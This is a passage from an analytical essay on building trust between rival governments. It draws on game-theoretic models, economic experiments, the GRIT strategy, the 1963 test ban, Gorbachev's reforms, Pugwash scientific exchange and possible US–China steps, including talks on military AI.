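Large steps look much better than small ones, but a wary government won't start with them. With the payoffs in Kydd's game, a security-seeking state accepts a first step twice as weighty as what follows (α = 2) only once its trust reaches 1/3. Starting from 0.1, it would need about four small steps to reach that level and then two large ones to pass 0.9, for a total of six. This is the best case for gradualism in these numbers, and it depends on the steps getting larger. A government that repeats the same small exchange needs nearly twice as many steps.

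In the table, every act counts as independent evidence. But a greedy state can decide once to cooperate while the stakes are low and cheat when they are high enough to make it worthwhile. Suppose that nine in ten security-seeking states and six in ten greedy ones would join a series of technical workshops, and that all of them would keep attending once they had joined. The first workshop would raise trust from 0.10 to 0.14. The next ten would not change it, because every state that attended the first would also attend the rest.

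Real rivals are probably somewhere in between, since keeping up a pretense takes discipline and officials change. But eleven years of workshops are worth much less than the table suggests, and it is hard to know how much less.

### Starting small

*Building rational cooperation* (Andreoni and Samuelson, 2006) reports an experiment that observed this kind of pretense. In it, 110 University of Wisconsin students played 1,100 two-round games, and no student met the same opponent twice. In each round, a player could either take some points or give the opponent three times as many. Taking always earned the player more, so the money alone gave everyone a reason to be greedy. Any genuine cooperation had to come from people who like to cooperate with others who do the same. The stakes of the two rounds always added up to ten points, but the split between them varied.

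Pairs did best when the stakes were somewhat higher in the second round than in the first. They earned an average of 32.7 points out of a possible 60 when the second round carried 60 percent of the stakes, compared with about 25 when a single round carried them all. Based on a fitted curve, the ideal second round was one and a half to two times the size of the first. Starting very small helped little, as pairs earned 26 points when the second round carried 90 percent of the stakes, hardly more than with a single round.

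The reason is that a tiny first round brought out a lot of cooperation that didn't last. When the first round held only 10 percent of the stakes, players cooperated 78 percent of the time in that round and 8 percent in the second. Among games in which both rounds had stakes, both players cooperated in the first round in 232. In the second round, both cooperated again in only 26 of these games, one player cheated the other in 79, and both held back in 127.

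Those figures are discouraging for anyone who hopes that the goodwill from a friendly opening will last. But they probably overstate the danger for governments. Every player knew that the second round was the last and that a reputation would be worth nothing after it, whereas Washington and Beijing will have to keep dealing with each other.

In a follow-up experiment, *Starting Small* (Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson, 2016), players chose the split themselves. They came to start small, and earned more than when the experimenters imposed the same split. This may be because agreeing to start small shows some willingness to cooperate.

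It takes more than two rounds to test whether raising the stakes in one jump works better than raising them in many steps. An experiment at Renmin University of China in Beijing tested this in July 2010 with 256 people, mostly students, in groups of four. In each round, every member chose whether to put a set number of points into a common pool. If all four contributed, each got back double what they had put in. If anyone didn't, those who had contributed lost their points. The participants didn't know what later rounds would require.

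| How the required payment changed | Groups in which all four paid, round 7 | Groups in which all four paid, round 12 |
|---|---|---|
| High from the start | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| Low for six rounds, then a jump to high | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Rising in equal steps to high by round 7 | 66.7% | 61.1% |

About 70 percent of the groups that started low succeeded while the payment stayed low. When the payment jumped, the share of people willing to pay fell by only about 15 percentage points, but the share of successful groups halved, because a group failed if even one member was too nervous to pay. With only 18 groups in each row, the advantage of small steps over the jump falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, but their advantage over starting high is clearer.

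In the Beijing experiment, no one could gain by letting the others down, so the only reason not to pay was fear that someone else wouldn't. In the Wisconsin experiment, players could profit by cheating, and most early cooperation collapsed. Together, the experiments suggest that raising the stakes slowly is a good way to keep two nervous, security-seeking states cooperating, but they give much less reason to think it protects a security-seeking state from a greedy one.

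### What slows governments down

Counting signals also assumes that observers agree on what an act means. Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2020) tested this assumption in *The Price of Peace*, using two survey experiments with Americans about the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Costly signals made people's beliefs diverge, as those who became more trusting were mostly the people who had needed the least reassurance, while skeptics barely changed their views.

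A real concession can leave two advisers further apart in how much they trust a rival. For example, one adviser might start with a probability of 0.6 that the rival is security-seeking, decide that the concession triples the odds, and end up at 0.82. The other might start at 0.2, think there must be a trick, multiply the odds by only 1.2, and end up at 0.23. If the second adviser has a veto, the concession has achieved almost nothing. The Purdue players who held back showed a milder form of this pattern, though they were members of the public, and officials may know more and have more to lose by being wrong.

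A change of leader undoes some of what a government has learned about its rival. An American official who spent ten years studying one Chinese leader would know less about the next, and Chinese officials have to start again more often. Suppose a government's trust in its rival has reached 0.9, and it thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the rival's new leader wants the same things as the old one. If the new leader wants different things, its trust would be 0.3. Its trust therefore drops to 0.72 when the new leader takes office, though nobody has done anything wrong, and it will take three or four small cooperative acts to restore it.

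Leaders' promises are also less credible because their successors may not keep them. Yoder cites James Fearon's argument that a public commitment binds the leader who made it better than it binds a successor facing different circumstances. This is a bigger problem for promises of peaceful intentions, which have to hold for decades, than for threats in a crisis, which have to hold for weeks. States that want to reassure a rival therefore have to rely more on acts that require an immediate sacrifice.

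Shifting power had a similar effect on American views of China. In the early 2000s, Yoder writes, China had shown little sign of wanting to overturn the existing order. But American observers couldn't tell whether it was only waiting to grow stronger, so the United States hedged. Years of good behavior had built less trust than one might expect, though hedging may not have been a mistake.

A rising state's aims can also look worse than they are. If a stronger power is already paying to keep the world economy open, a rising state that wants the same thing may prefer to let the stronger power keep paying. Yoder gives the example of late 19th-century Britain, which couldn't tell whether a protectionist United States shared its liberal aims. American officials have had the same trouble interpreting China's reluctance to contribute to global public goods.

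Opponents at home also make trust harder to build. A leader who backs down from a threat looks weak, and the fear of that embarrassment makes the threat easier to believe. This fear adds less credibility to a promise of restraint, because hawkish voters are unlikely to punish a leader for abandoning a concession to a rival. Yoder notes that in experiments, the public punished broken assurances less than broken threats, or not at all.

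The two publics may be less hawkish than their leaders fear. In parallel survey experiments on the U.S.–China tariff war, between 67 and 72 percent of Americans approved of answering a Chinese tariff cut with an American one, whether the American cut was smaller, equal or larger. Among Chinese respondents, approval ranged from 77 to 84 percent. But support dropped sharply when a respondent's own country had cut tariffs first and the other made a smaller cut in return. A leader who moves first therefore takes a political risk that depends on the rival's response. Tariff cuts also save shoppers money, which an exchange on AI safety would not, so support for such an exchange might be weaker.

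### The price of strict reciprocity

Many advocates of gradual exchange advise each government to cooperate when the other cooperates and refuse when it refuses. Haynes and Yoder, in *Trust, cooperation, and the tradeoffs of reciprocity* (2024), use a model to show that a government that follows this advice gets more cooperation now but learns less about what its rival wants. If the government reliably rewards cooperation, even a hostile state has a strong reason to cooperate.

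In a hypothetical example, a government starts with a trust of 0.3, meaning it sees a 30 percent chance that its rival is security-seeking rather than greedy. Suppose that under strict reciprocity, 95 percent of security-seeking rivals and 80 percent of greedy ones cooperate. The chance of cooperation is then about 85 percent, but seeing it raises trust only to 0.34. Now suppose the government's response depends less on what its rival does, so a greedy rival gains less by pretending. If 80 percent of security-seeking rivals and 20 percent of greedy ones still cooperate, the chance of cooperation falls to 38 percent, but seeing it should raise trust to 0.63.

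The better policy depends on what the government needs. If it mostly wants both sides to keep dangerous AI models out of terrorists' hands, the rival's motives may not matter much, and strict reciprocity produces more cooperation. If it is considering a later agreement that would leave it exposed, it has to learn the rival's motives, and it may have to give up some cooperation to do so. Haynes and Yoder illustrate this trade-off with British foreign policy before the First World War and apply it to present U.S.–China relations. Gradualists usually want the same exchanges to produce cooperation and reveal motives, but in this model the exchanges often can't do both.

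### Does trust really break faster than it forms?

For some kinds of cooperation, trust builds slowly and breaks quickly even when the observer is neither angry nor biased. This is because how much the observer should learn from a refusal to cooperate depends on how often each type of state would refuse.

| Share of security-seeking states that cooperate | Share of greedy states that cooperate | Trust after cooperation, starting from 0.5 | Trust after a refusal, starting from 0.5 |
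|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 57% | 10% | 0.85 | 0.32 |

The top row describes an easy exchange that nearly every security-seeking state would keep up. Taking part is therefore weak evidence of good intentions, while a refusal divides the odds of good intentions by four. Restoring those odds would take more than three cooperative acts. The bottom row describes a step so demanding that many security-seeking states refuse it, so a single act of cooperation outweighs two refusals. Trust therefore breaks faster than it forms in the easy exchanges that gradualists recommend starting with, and the opposite is true of more demanding steps.

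The top row may still exaggerate the harm if security-seeking states often pull out for reasons other than greed, such as a quarrel over Taiwan. In the Purdue experiment, security-seeking players needlessly held back 43.4 percent of the time. Even if every greedy player had held back, a refusal should have lowered trust only from 0.50 to 0.30, which is far from proof of greed. Deliberate cheating is stronger evidence because a security-seeking state has little reason to do it. If a greedy state were 20 times as likely to cheat, one clear case would cancel more than seven small acts of cooperation.

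It is harder to establish whether people react more strongly to bad acts than they should. In *How Conflicts Escalate*, Krakovsky quotes the psychologist Keysar: "To undo a negative action, you have to go beyond reciprocating in kind." This supports the popular view that people overreact, but it concerns slights between individuals. Yoder and Haynes report how much trust rose after players saw cooperation, but not how much it fell after a refusal. Andreoni and Samuelson recorded what players did, which is only indirect evidence of what they believed.

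The Beijing experiment gives mixed evidence on whether trust breaks quickly. Groups that succeeded in one round nearly always succeeded in the next if the payment stayed the same, so their cooperation was not fragile. Groups that failed succeeded in the next round less than 20 percent of the time, and often never. After 12 rounds, the experimenters shuffled everyone into new groups. At first, 86.1 percent of people who had gone through the gradual version were willing to pay, compared with 73.9 percent of the others, but this extra confidence in strangers was gone by the second round, after one disappointment.

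Failed groups found it especially hard to recover. Members learned that someone had not paid, but not how many, so three willing people could each conclude that the others would never pay. Once they stopped paying, they could not discover their mistake. Pairs in Wisconsin also rarely recovered in a two-round game. When both rounds had stakes and both players held back in the first, they both cooperated in the second only 19 times out of 343. In 16 of those 19 cases, the second round carried a fifth of the stakes or less.

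Governments can fall into the same trap. Suppose that two of them need a trust of 0.25 to take the smallest step available, and that a quarrel lowers their trust from 0.30 to 0.20. One or two small cooperative acts would reverse the drop, but neither side now trusts the other enough to take the first one. Suspending an exchange, as Beijing has done with military talks in protest at American policy, also removes chances for either side to show good faith. Distrust may last so long mainly because the two sides stop giving each other evidence of trustworthiness, so a government that wants to recover trust has a reason to keep some small exchange going through a quarrel.

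## Who should move first, and how large should the step be?

When two governments trust each other too little for either to take the first step, they can wait for each other indefinitely. In his 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender*, the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a plan for ending such a deadlock. One side would start making peaceful gestures without first negotiating a bargain, and would continue for some time even if the other side did nothing. He called the plan graduated reciprocation in tension reduction, or GRIT.

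### Osgood's plan

The initiator first announces that it has adopted a policy of reducing tension. *Biden Must Heed JFK's Lessons on Rolling Back Nuclear Dangers* (Bunn, 2023) explains that its first step should be large enough for the rival to notice but small enough not to endanger the initiator. The initiator invites the rival to respond but lets it choose how, because when tension is high the rival would probably think any specific demand excessive.

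If the rival reciprocates, the initiator takes a somewhat larger step next. If it doesn't, the initiator keeps taking small steps until the change of policy is hard to deny. If the rival does something warlike, the initiator retaliates just enough to show that the new policy isn't weakness, and then continues with it.

Under Osgood's other rules, quoted in Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), the steps should vary in subject and place, and the rival shouldn't be able to predict them. But the initiator should announce each step before carrying it out, so that the rival can compare the action with the promise. In 1980, Osgood expanded his list of criteria to ten and put much more emphasis on protecting the initiator from a rival that cheats.

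The steps don't have to involve weapons. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit* (1961), Osgood's working definition covered any military, cultural, economic or diplomatic activity that was peaceful in itself and offered "a template for equivalent activities on the other side".

### How GRIT differs from tit-for-tat

Tit-for-tat is a strategy of cooperating in the first round and then copying the other side's last move. *The Morality and Practicality of Tit for Tat* describes how it came out best in Robert Axelrod's tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round of that game, a player gains by cheating, whatever the other does, though both do better if they both cooperate than if they both cheat. But two tit-for-tat players who have started to cheat each other will never stop, because each is copying the other.

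A GRIT player can break this cycle, but it has to accept some losses first. Suppose two security-seeking governments are stuck in mutual refusal over a small matter. Each would gain 0.2 per round from cooperation, and each loses 0.1 when it takes a step that the other ignores. If one government takes five steps before the other responds, it loses 0.5, which it recovers after three rounds of cooperation. If the other government is greedy and never responds, the first loses 0.1 a round until it gives up.

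Persistence may be weaker evidence of good intentions than it appears. In Kydd's game, both types of state lose the same amount by cooperating alone, so if a state is certain of being ignored, its persistence doesn't show which type it is. Unreturned steps are informative only if the initiator had some hope of an answer, or if a security-seeking state would value the step more even without one.

GRIT also gives a greedy rival a reason to respond to the small steps, since each response brings a larger step that may be worth exploiting. Haynes and Yoder found the same problem with strict reciprocity. Osgood's rule of continuing even if the rival doesn't respond weakens this incentive, because the rival gets the early steps either way. But his rule of enlarging the steps after each response restores it.

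### Laboratory tests

The psychologist Svenn Lindskold and others tested GRIT by having people play the prisoner's dilemma against a simulated opponent. In Lindskold's *Conciliation with Simultaneous or Sequential Interaction* (1979), the opponent announced a conciliatory policy and carried it out, with some retaliation.

In *Cooperators, Competitors, and Response to GRIT*, Lindskold, Walters and Koutsourais (1983) sorted 87 people into cooperators and competitors, then had each play 30 rounds against an opponent. The opponent cooperated half the time in the first ten rounds. In the next ten, it followed GRIT, followed tit-for-tat or cooperated every time. Only GRIT led people to cooperate, and it worked on competitors as well as cooperators. The failure of unconditional cooperation supports Osgood's view that conciliation needs a clear explanation and some readiness to retaliate.

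A GRIT player communicates as well as acts, so the communication might explain the difference. *Response to Strategy and Communication in an Arms Race-Disarmament Dilemma* (Betz, 1991) separated the effects of the two. Eighty people played a game with six levels of cooperation, which the experimenter described as an arms race. GRIT produced more cooperation than tit-for-tat, and GRIT with communication produced the most.

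The plan also worked after a bad start. Lindskold, Betz and Walters (1986), in *Transforming Competitive or Cooperative Climates*, ran two studies with a total of 200 people. In the first, the opponent began by being unresponsive, refusing all cooperation, answering competition faster than cooperation, or using threats to exploit the player. When it switched to clearly announced conciliation, people cooperated significantly more, whichever kind of hostility they had met. In the second, the opponent threatened, insulted or challenged people before it conciliated, and they again responded to the conciliation. When it then went back to competing without announcement, people became highly competitive again.

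Those results are more encouraging than the Purdue experiment, in which many security-seeking players refused to take a chance. But the statements from Lindskold's simulated opponent were always truthful during the conciliatory phase, so the experiments show that people respond to honest conciliation, but not whether they could tell it from a trick. A government has to be able to tell the difference before it can lower its guard. The 1986 result also suggests that cooperation achieved through GRIT may be no sturdier than any other kind.

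### Did Kennedy try it in 1963?

Advocates of GRIT often cite the months after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. In a speech at American University on June 10, 1963, President John F. Kennedy called for a new attitude toward the Soviet Union, announced talks in Moscow on a nuclear test ban, and said the United States would stop testing in the atmosphere as long as other countries did too (Realtime1960s' *President Kennedy Proposes “Strategy of Peace” at American University* gives the terms of his promise).

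The Soviets responded quickly. Bunn writes that they stopped jamming the Voice of America so that their citizens could hear the speech, and printed it in full in two national newspapers. According to Clinton St. Quarterly, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers five days after the speech. Within ten days, the two governments agreed to set up their first hotline, and within about six weeks they completed the Limited Test Ban Treaty. In the following months, each announced cuts in military spending and in the production of nuclear weapons material. They consulted informally about these cuts but did not negotiate them in detail or verify them. Khrushchev called this approach "a policy of reciprocal example".

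The sociologist Amitai Etzioni named this sequence "the Kennedy Experiment" and thought it had worked almost too well. In his account, as reported by Clinton St. Quarterly, the Soviets were offering their own initiatives by autumn, and Washington had to reciprocate or spoil the new mood. With West Germany objecting, public hopes high, and an election year near, the Kennedy administration slowed down. If Etzioni is right, a government that starts such a process can lose control of its pace, which may be why governments usually prefer negotiations.

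Kennedy may not have been following Osgood's plan. Bunn says Kennedy drew on Osgood's ideas, and Kennedy's papers list Osgood's book. But McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, said that he had not heard of GRIT until many years later and that Kennedy had planned no initiatives beyond the speech. We can still learn from an improvised sequence whether unilateral steps draw responses, but we can't learn much about Osgood's detailed rules.

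The rival explanation is the missile crisis. The Arms Control Association writes that after it, both governments were eager to ease tension and calm public fears of fallout. Khrushchev moved before Kennedy did. In a letter of December 19, 1962, he dropped his absolute opposition to inspections for a test ban, though the two sides then argued over how many there should be. According to American University's *Norman Cousins JFK's Historic Peace Speech*, Cousins, a private go-between, returned from seeing Khrushchev in April 1963 and reported that Khrushchev was frustrated by Kennedy's tepid response. Kennedy asked how he could reassure him, and Cousins suggested the speech.

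The timing gives each explanation some support. More than seven months passed after the crisis without a treaty, and one followed within weeks of the speech. But the speech announced the Moscow talks, so it can't have persuaded the Soviets to hold them. The treaty also avoided the dispute over inspections by leaving out underground tests. The crisis seems to explain why both leaders wanted an agreement, while the speech may have helped them reach one that summer.

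An earlier attempt also suggests that circumstances matter a great deal. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) recounts that in March 1958, the Soviet Union offered to stop testing nuclear weapons if the United States and Britain did the same. The three countries took seven months to agree, and all hurried through more tests in the meantime. The moratorium held without a treaty for nearly three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. The next year, the nuclear powers carried out a record 178 tests.

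Even on Etzioni's reading, the two governments probably learned little about each other's aims from the 1963 steps. Kennedy could have resumed testing at any time, and a greedy state worried about fallout or accidental war would have taken many of the same steps. Kydd dates the first important costly signal of peaceful Soviet intentions to 1987, 24 years later. The Kennedy experiment is better evidence that unilateral steps can lower tension than that they can build trust.

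### Gorbachev's large steps

Mikhail Gorbachev became the Soviet leader in 1985, when trust between the United States and the Soviet Union was very low. President Ronald Reagan had said that the Soviets reserved the right to lie and cheat, and officials in his administration thought the Soviets had broken every arms agreement they had signed. Gorbachev made large changes, many of them inside his own country, rather than beginning with the modest exchanges we would expect if trust had to start small.

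In 1986, Gorbachev released the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov from internal exile. Reagan's secretary of state, George Shultz, later wrote that the release had impressed some of Gorbachev's most severe skeptics. Between 1986 and 1988, exit visas issued to Soviet Jews rose from 1,000 to 80,000. Glasnost, or openness, allowed much freer speech, and perestroika, or restructuring, legalized some private enterprise. In December 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the signal that Kydd regards as the turning point. By May 1988, Reagan was saying that his description of the Soviet Union as an "evil empire" belonged to another era.

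Gorbachev also made large military concessions. In December 1988, he announced troop cuts, and he accepted core Western proposals on conventional forces in Europe. Collins (1999), in *Reply*, argues that this resembled GRIT, though Gorbachev may not have had GRIT in mind. The United States responded much more weakly than Osgood would have hoped. Collins says that the Reagan administration seemed intent on accepting the concessions without reciprocating and credited them to its own toughness, and that the next administration was still cautious in early 1989.

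That reaction shows how a step that requires a large sacrifice can still fail as a signal. If observers think pressure forced a concession, they will expect that a greedy state would have made it too, so it gives them no reason to trust the initiator more. An unanswered step can also reduce the initiator's own trust. Collins thinks the West's habit of taking concessions for granted helps explain why Russians felt betrayed in the 1990s.

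Scholars disagree about how much Gorbachev's initiatives explain. Forsberg (1999), in *Power, interests and trust*, says the end of the Cold War can be told as a story of developing trust. Ralph (1999), in *Security dilemmas and the end of the Cold War*, accepts that GRIT helped end the military conflict but argues that the Cold War was about more than the military balance. Lebow (1999), in *The rise and fall of the Cold War in comparative perspective*, objects that a near-exclusive focus on Gorbachev is too narrow, since the conflict had been changing before him. On any of these accounts, American officials became much more trusting after Gorbachev took large steps.

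### Why reform at home can be a safer signal

A recent model of trust-building through domestic policy offers an explanation. In most arms control, how much a state gains from cooperating depends heavily on whether its rival cooperates too. A state that destroys its missiles is in danger if its rival secretly keeps its own. Domestic reform is different because most of its benefits and drawbacks don't depend on what the rival does. Gorbachev expected glasnost to reduce corruption and make the economy more efficient, and the United States could do little to prevent those gains.

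The payoffs of Kydd's game show how much this matters. Let β be the share of a first step's payoff that doesn't depend on the rival. For that share, a security-seeking state gets 1 from reform and 2/3 from refusing it, and a greedy state gets the reverse. The rest of the payoff works as before. A greedy state still gives up α/3 by taking the step, where α is the step's weight relative to what comes later, so a step must still weigh at least 2*t* to deter it. But a security-seeking state now has less to fear from being ignored, and will accept any step up to

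α = 2*t* / (1 − 2*t* − 2β(1 − *t*)).

With trust, *t*, at only 0.1, the range of useful steps widens quickly.

| Share of the payoff that doesn't depend on the rival, β | Smallest α that works | Largest α that works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.77 |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 2.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | no limit |

When half of the payoff doesn't depend on the rival, a security-seeking state will take even a huge step at very low trust, but a greedy one won't, so the step no longer has to be exactly the right size. The model also allows a state to move first knowing that its rival won't reciprocate, if it trusts the rival moderately and its choice depends fairly little on what the rival does. This looks much like Gorbachev's experience.

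The weak point is inferring what a government wants abroad from what it does at home. The table assumes that every security-seeking state wants the reform and no greedy state does, but a greedy Soviet leader might also have wanted a stronger economy, to compete better later. If 80 percent of security-seeking states and 30 percent of greedy ones would carry out the reform, trust would rise from 0.10 to 0.23, which is useful but far from decisive. A senior CIA analyst recalled that until the autumn of 1988, doubters could still argue that the Soviet system would drift back to its old ways, so even revolutionary reforms took two or three years to overcome those doubts.

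The link also depends on who is watching. American officials took liberal reforms in Moscow as a good sign, but in 1958 they also warmed to Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, after he cracked down on Egyptian Communists. In both cases, they were reassured by evidence that the other government's aims were compatible with their own.

Gorbachev's case therefore changes the gradualist rule. A first step should expose little to the rival, but it can involve giving up a great deal that a greedy government would want to keep.

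### Freeman's steps for the United States and China

Freeman starts her reassurance spiral with unilateral steps, as Osgood did, and ranks them by how much they demand of the country taking them. In her lists, strategic stability talks are about nuclear forces. The "gray zone" covers coercion short of open force.

| Cost | The United States could | China could |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Restate its commitment to a peaceful outcome over Taiwan; make surveillance flights and naval transits more routine; hold more meetings between leaders, officials and officers; reinforce the rules for encounters at sea and in the air | Show willingness to use military communication channels; join talks on guidelines for military AI |
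| Moderate | Declare that it doesn't seek regime change in China; restate its "one China" policy and stick to it | Pledge more visas for American scholars; let some American journalists return |
| High | Seek an agreement on military AI; promote civilian space cooperation; hold strategic stability talks | Be more open about planned operations and reduce gray-zone activity; be more open about military advances; hold strategic stability talks |

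AI appears at opposite ends of the two lists. Joining talks would be easy for Beijing, because it already takes part in writing rules for AI and such talks have strong international support. An American president who sought an agreement would go against years of policy and risk looking "soft" on Xi. An observer could therefore learn more about Washington than about Beijing from the same meeting.

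Freeman thinks the stronger side usually has to begin, so she suggests that Washington make one or two moves that concede little, perhaps in remarks by the president. China has tended to react to American initiatives during periods of tension, and she thinks it would probably respond with a similar move. For example, she says American outreach appears to have led both countries to roll back tariffs in May 2025.

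The stronger side can more easily absorb the loss if the other side exploits its step, so its step must be larger to reveal as much about its intentions. The historical record is mixed on who should begin. Gorbachev moved first as leader of the weaker superpower, and Khrushchev made his offer on inspections before Kennedy gave his speech. But in 1991, President George H. W. Bush withdrew most American short-range nuclear weapons from abroad, and Moscow responded with similar cuts. Bunn calls these the fastest nuclear reductions ever, but they came after the two sides had already built considerable trust.

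A more recent American initiative was less successful. The Biden administration pledged not to test missiles that destroy satellites and scatter debris. By June 2023, scores of countries had joined the initiative, but Russia and China had not.

Each side has reasons to hold back. Freeman says that Beijing's fixed positions on Taiwan and its maritime claims lead it to react in ways that alarm the United States and its allies, and that its preference for secrecy makes reassurance harder. China has seen Trump change course rapidly, and Xi could be embarrassed if he invested in an understanding that Washington then dropped. Freeman also sees grounds for hope, since Xi seems to want a less volatile relationship and Trump likes personal deals and tit-for-tat moves.

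### Would the cheap steps prove anything?

Freeman mostly uses "cost" to mean political difficulty at home, not a burden that falls more heavily on greedy governments. Many of her easy steps repeat existing policy, so nearly any government would take them. Suppose that 95 percent of security-seeking governments and 90 percent of greedy ones would restate their commitment to peace over Taiwan. Ten such statements, even if each counted as new evidence, would raise trust from 0.10 to only 0.16. A single step that 80 percent of security-seeking governments and 40 percent of greedy ones would take would raise it to 0.18.

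A few of the steps that require little sacrifice could reveal more over time. Freeman notes that military hotlines are often among the first things China cuts off when American policy on Taiwan angers it. Beijing gives up almost nothing by promising to keep them open when relations are calm, but keeping that promise during a quarrel would mean giving up a means of protest. Likewise, if American patrols were more routine, Washington would find it harder to use a sudden patrol as a threat. In both cases, each side would learn about the other from its conduct under strain, which is a good argument for Osgood's rule of continuing through setbacks.

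A step that is politically painful at home may also reveal little about a government's aims abroad. A greedy president might accept being called soft to get an agreement that he expected to exploit. China could readmit journalists and scholars with little risk that the United States would exploit the move militarily, so these steps come closest to Gorbachev's reforms. But a government may shut out reporters to protect its rule at home, whatever its aims abroad, so readmitting them would be only weak evidence of those aims. China's detailed domestic rules on AI are also only weak evidence of its aims abroad.

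Freeman mentions the most informative proposal outside her tables. The United States could refrain from expanding missile defenses in the Indo-Pacific, in a way that China could verify, and say plainly that it was doing so to reassure China. A government that hoped to attack China without fear of retaliation would badly want those defenses, while one that only wanted to deter an attack might manage without some of them. The allies that the defenses protect would bear part of the risk, so Washington could begin by postponing one planned deployment for a fixed period.

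## What did scientific exchange achieve between the United States and the Soviet Union?

Xiao wants the United States and China to begin with exchanges between technical experts, as do MacCarthy and Schonander. American and Soviet scientists started meeting regularly in 1957, and the two countries' nuclear weapons laboratories later cooperated until 2014. Much of what we know about these contacts comes from the scientists who took part, and they are naturally inclined to think the contacts mattered.

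### How contact might build trust

Scientists who work together have to agree on what they are measuring and how, so they develop a shared technical vocabulary. They learn how capable their counterparts are and what worries them. They also make friends, who may keep talking when their governments have stopped. If some of them advise leaders, they can pass on ideas from abroad. And when the two sides promise each other data or visits and then deliver, they build a record of keeping their promises.

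The record of how each side kept its promises bears most directly on trust between governments, if the governments themselves had to keep those promises and could have gained by breaking them. Other effects of exchange are less direct. A shared vocabulary helps officials tell cheating from a faulty measurement. Friendship teaches physicists about each other, but their governments may want something quite different. An exchange can therefore be very useful without much changing how far the two governments trust each other.

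### Pugwash and the 1963 test ban

Soviet and Western scientists had almost no contact under Stalin. In *The early days of Pugwash*, published in Physics Today, the physicist Joseph Rotblat recalls that he and an American colleague began planning a conference with Soviet scientists soon after Stalin's death in 1953. In July 1957, 22 scientists from ten countries met in the Canadian village of Pugwash to discuss the dangers of nuclear weapons. The annual conferences that followed kept the village's name and had grown to 175 participants by 1962 (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018, *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*). Participants came as individuals, which made Pugwash an early example of Track 2 talks.

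The delegates' independence had limits. The historian John Krige, writing in Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues (2019), *Article Review Forum No. 852*, points out that Communist governments chose their delegates and told them what line to take. He adds that Western delegates were hardly independent either. Jerome Wiesner, a presidential science adviser, could be relied on to present the views then held in Washington, whatever his official role at a meeting. Delegates like these were less likely to say what they thought, but they could take ideas home to people in power.

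One idea that spread this way concerned a ban on nuclear tests. Physics Today recounts that diplomats from both sides had suggested such a ban in 1957 as a manageable first step in arms control, and that the Americans wanted scientists from East and West to work out how to police it. Official experts agreed on a system of 160 to 170 monitoring posts. The Western plan based on their report would have needed about 10,000 staff, more than twice as many as the United Nations Secretariat had. But the experts' technical agreement did not commit their governments to anything. By November 1961, according to the test-ban history *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, the Soviet government no longer accepted the report as a basis for talks.

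Underground tests were the hardest problem, because they could look like earthquakes on a seismometer. The United States wanted to send inspectors to the site of any suspicious tremor, and the Soviets feared the inspectors would spy. At the Pugwash conference in London in September 1962, three American and three Soviet scientists suggested using "black boxes", sealed seismic instruments that would need no staff.

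Leaders heard of the idea quickly. On September 29, one of Kennedy's advisers brought up automatic stations during a discussion of a Soviet offer (*Meeting on the Soviet Union on 29 September 1962*, Presidential Recordings Digital Edition). In November, the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, told Parliament that the stations might reduce the number of unidentified tremors but would not remove the need for verification (Hansard, 1962). In his letter to Kennedy that December, Khrushchev offered three sites for unmanned stations.

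Unofficial ideas are easy to propose because no government has to defend them, but when Khrushchev and Kennedy discussed the boxes, neither knew whose idea they were. Khrushchev described them as a British proposal that the United States had accepted. In *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, Kennedy (1963) replied that he had heard of them as a Soviet proposal, and that the Americans who signed it had spoken only for themselves and were not seismologists. He also thought the three sites were in the wrong places, since a station had to be in an earthquake zone to help identify earthquakes. Khrushchev agreed to move two of them, but he would accept only two or three inspections a year, while Kennedy's negotiator had asked for eight to ten.

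British Pugwash (2025) says that the 1962 meeting and the discussions after it influenced the 1963 treaty, and the Arms Control Association's *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too* says that Pugwash laid groundwork for it. The claim is weak, at least for the black boxes. The treaty had no use for them because it left out underground tests and set up no organization to monitor compliance. The idea for the treaty also predated the London conference. A year earlier, each side had proposed something close to its terms and the other had refused. In September 1961, Kennedy and Macmillan offered to ban tests in the atmosphere, with each country relying on its own instruments to check the others, but the Soviet Union refused. In November, it proposed a ban on tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in space, checked in the same way, with a moratorium on underground tests. The Western powers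 refused, partly because they wanted to remain free to test.

Pugwash may have had more influence on how people thought about testing. It was one of the first places where scientists discussed the health dangers of fallout. Krige suggests looking for its effect on the treaty in those discussions, since even the State Department's short history of the treaty mentions public attention to fallout. Kraft and colleagues say Pugwash arguably changed the climate of opinion and may also have influenced policy directly, but they caution that informal channels are hard to assess and that many relevant records remain classified.

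Missile defense is a better example of Pugwash's influence. Matthew Evangelista, who studied the movement in Soviet archives, writes that the Soviet participants did not at first accept that leaving both countries open to retaliation could make them safer. American scientists worked hard to persuade them that anti-missile systems should be limited for this reason. In 1972, the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, and Kraft and colleagues cite Evangelista's research on the part Pugwash played in preparing it. If he is right, contact between scientists helped make a major agreement possible by changing the Soviets' view of their own interests. But they could have changed that view without trusting the United States any more.

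### Seismometers in Kazakhstan

In the 1980s, the Reagan administration repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations of the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. The two countries had signed the treaty in 1974, limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the size of the Hiroshima bomb. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) argues that the accusation rested largely on a measurement error. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group that wanted to end testing, but the paper's technical argument is easy to follow.

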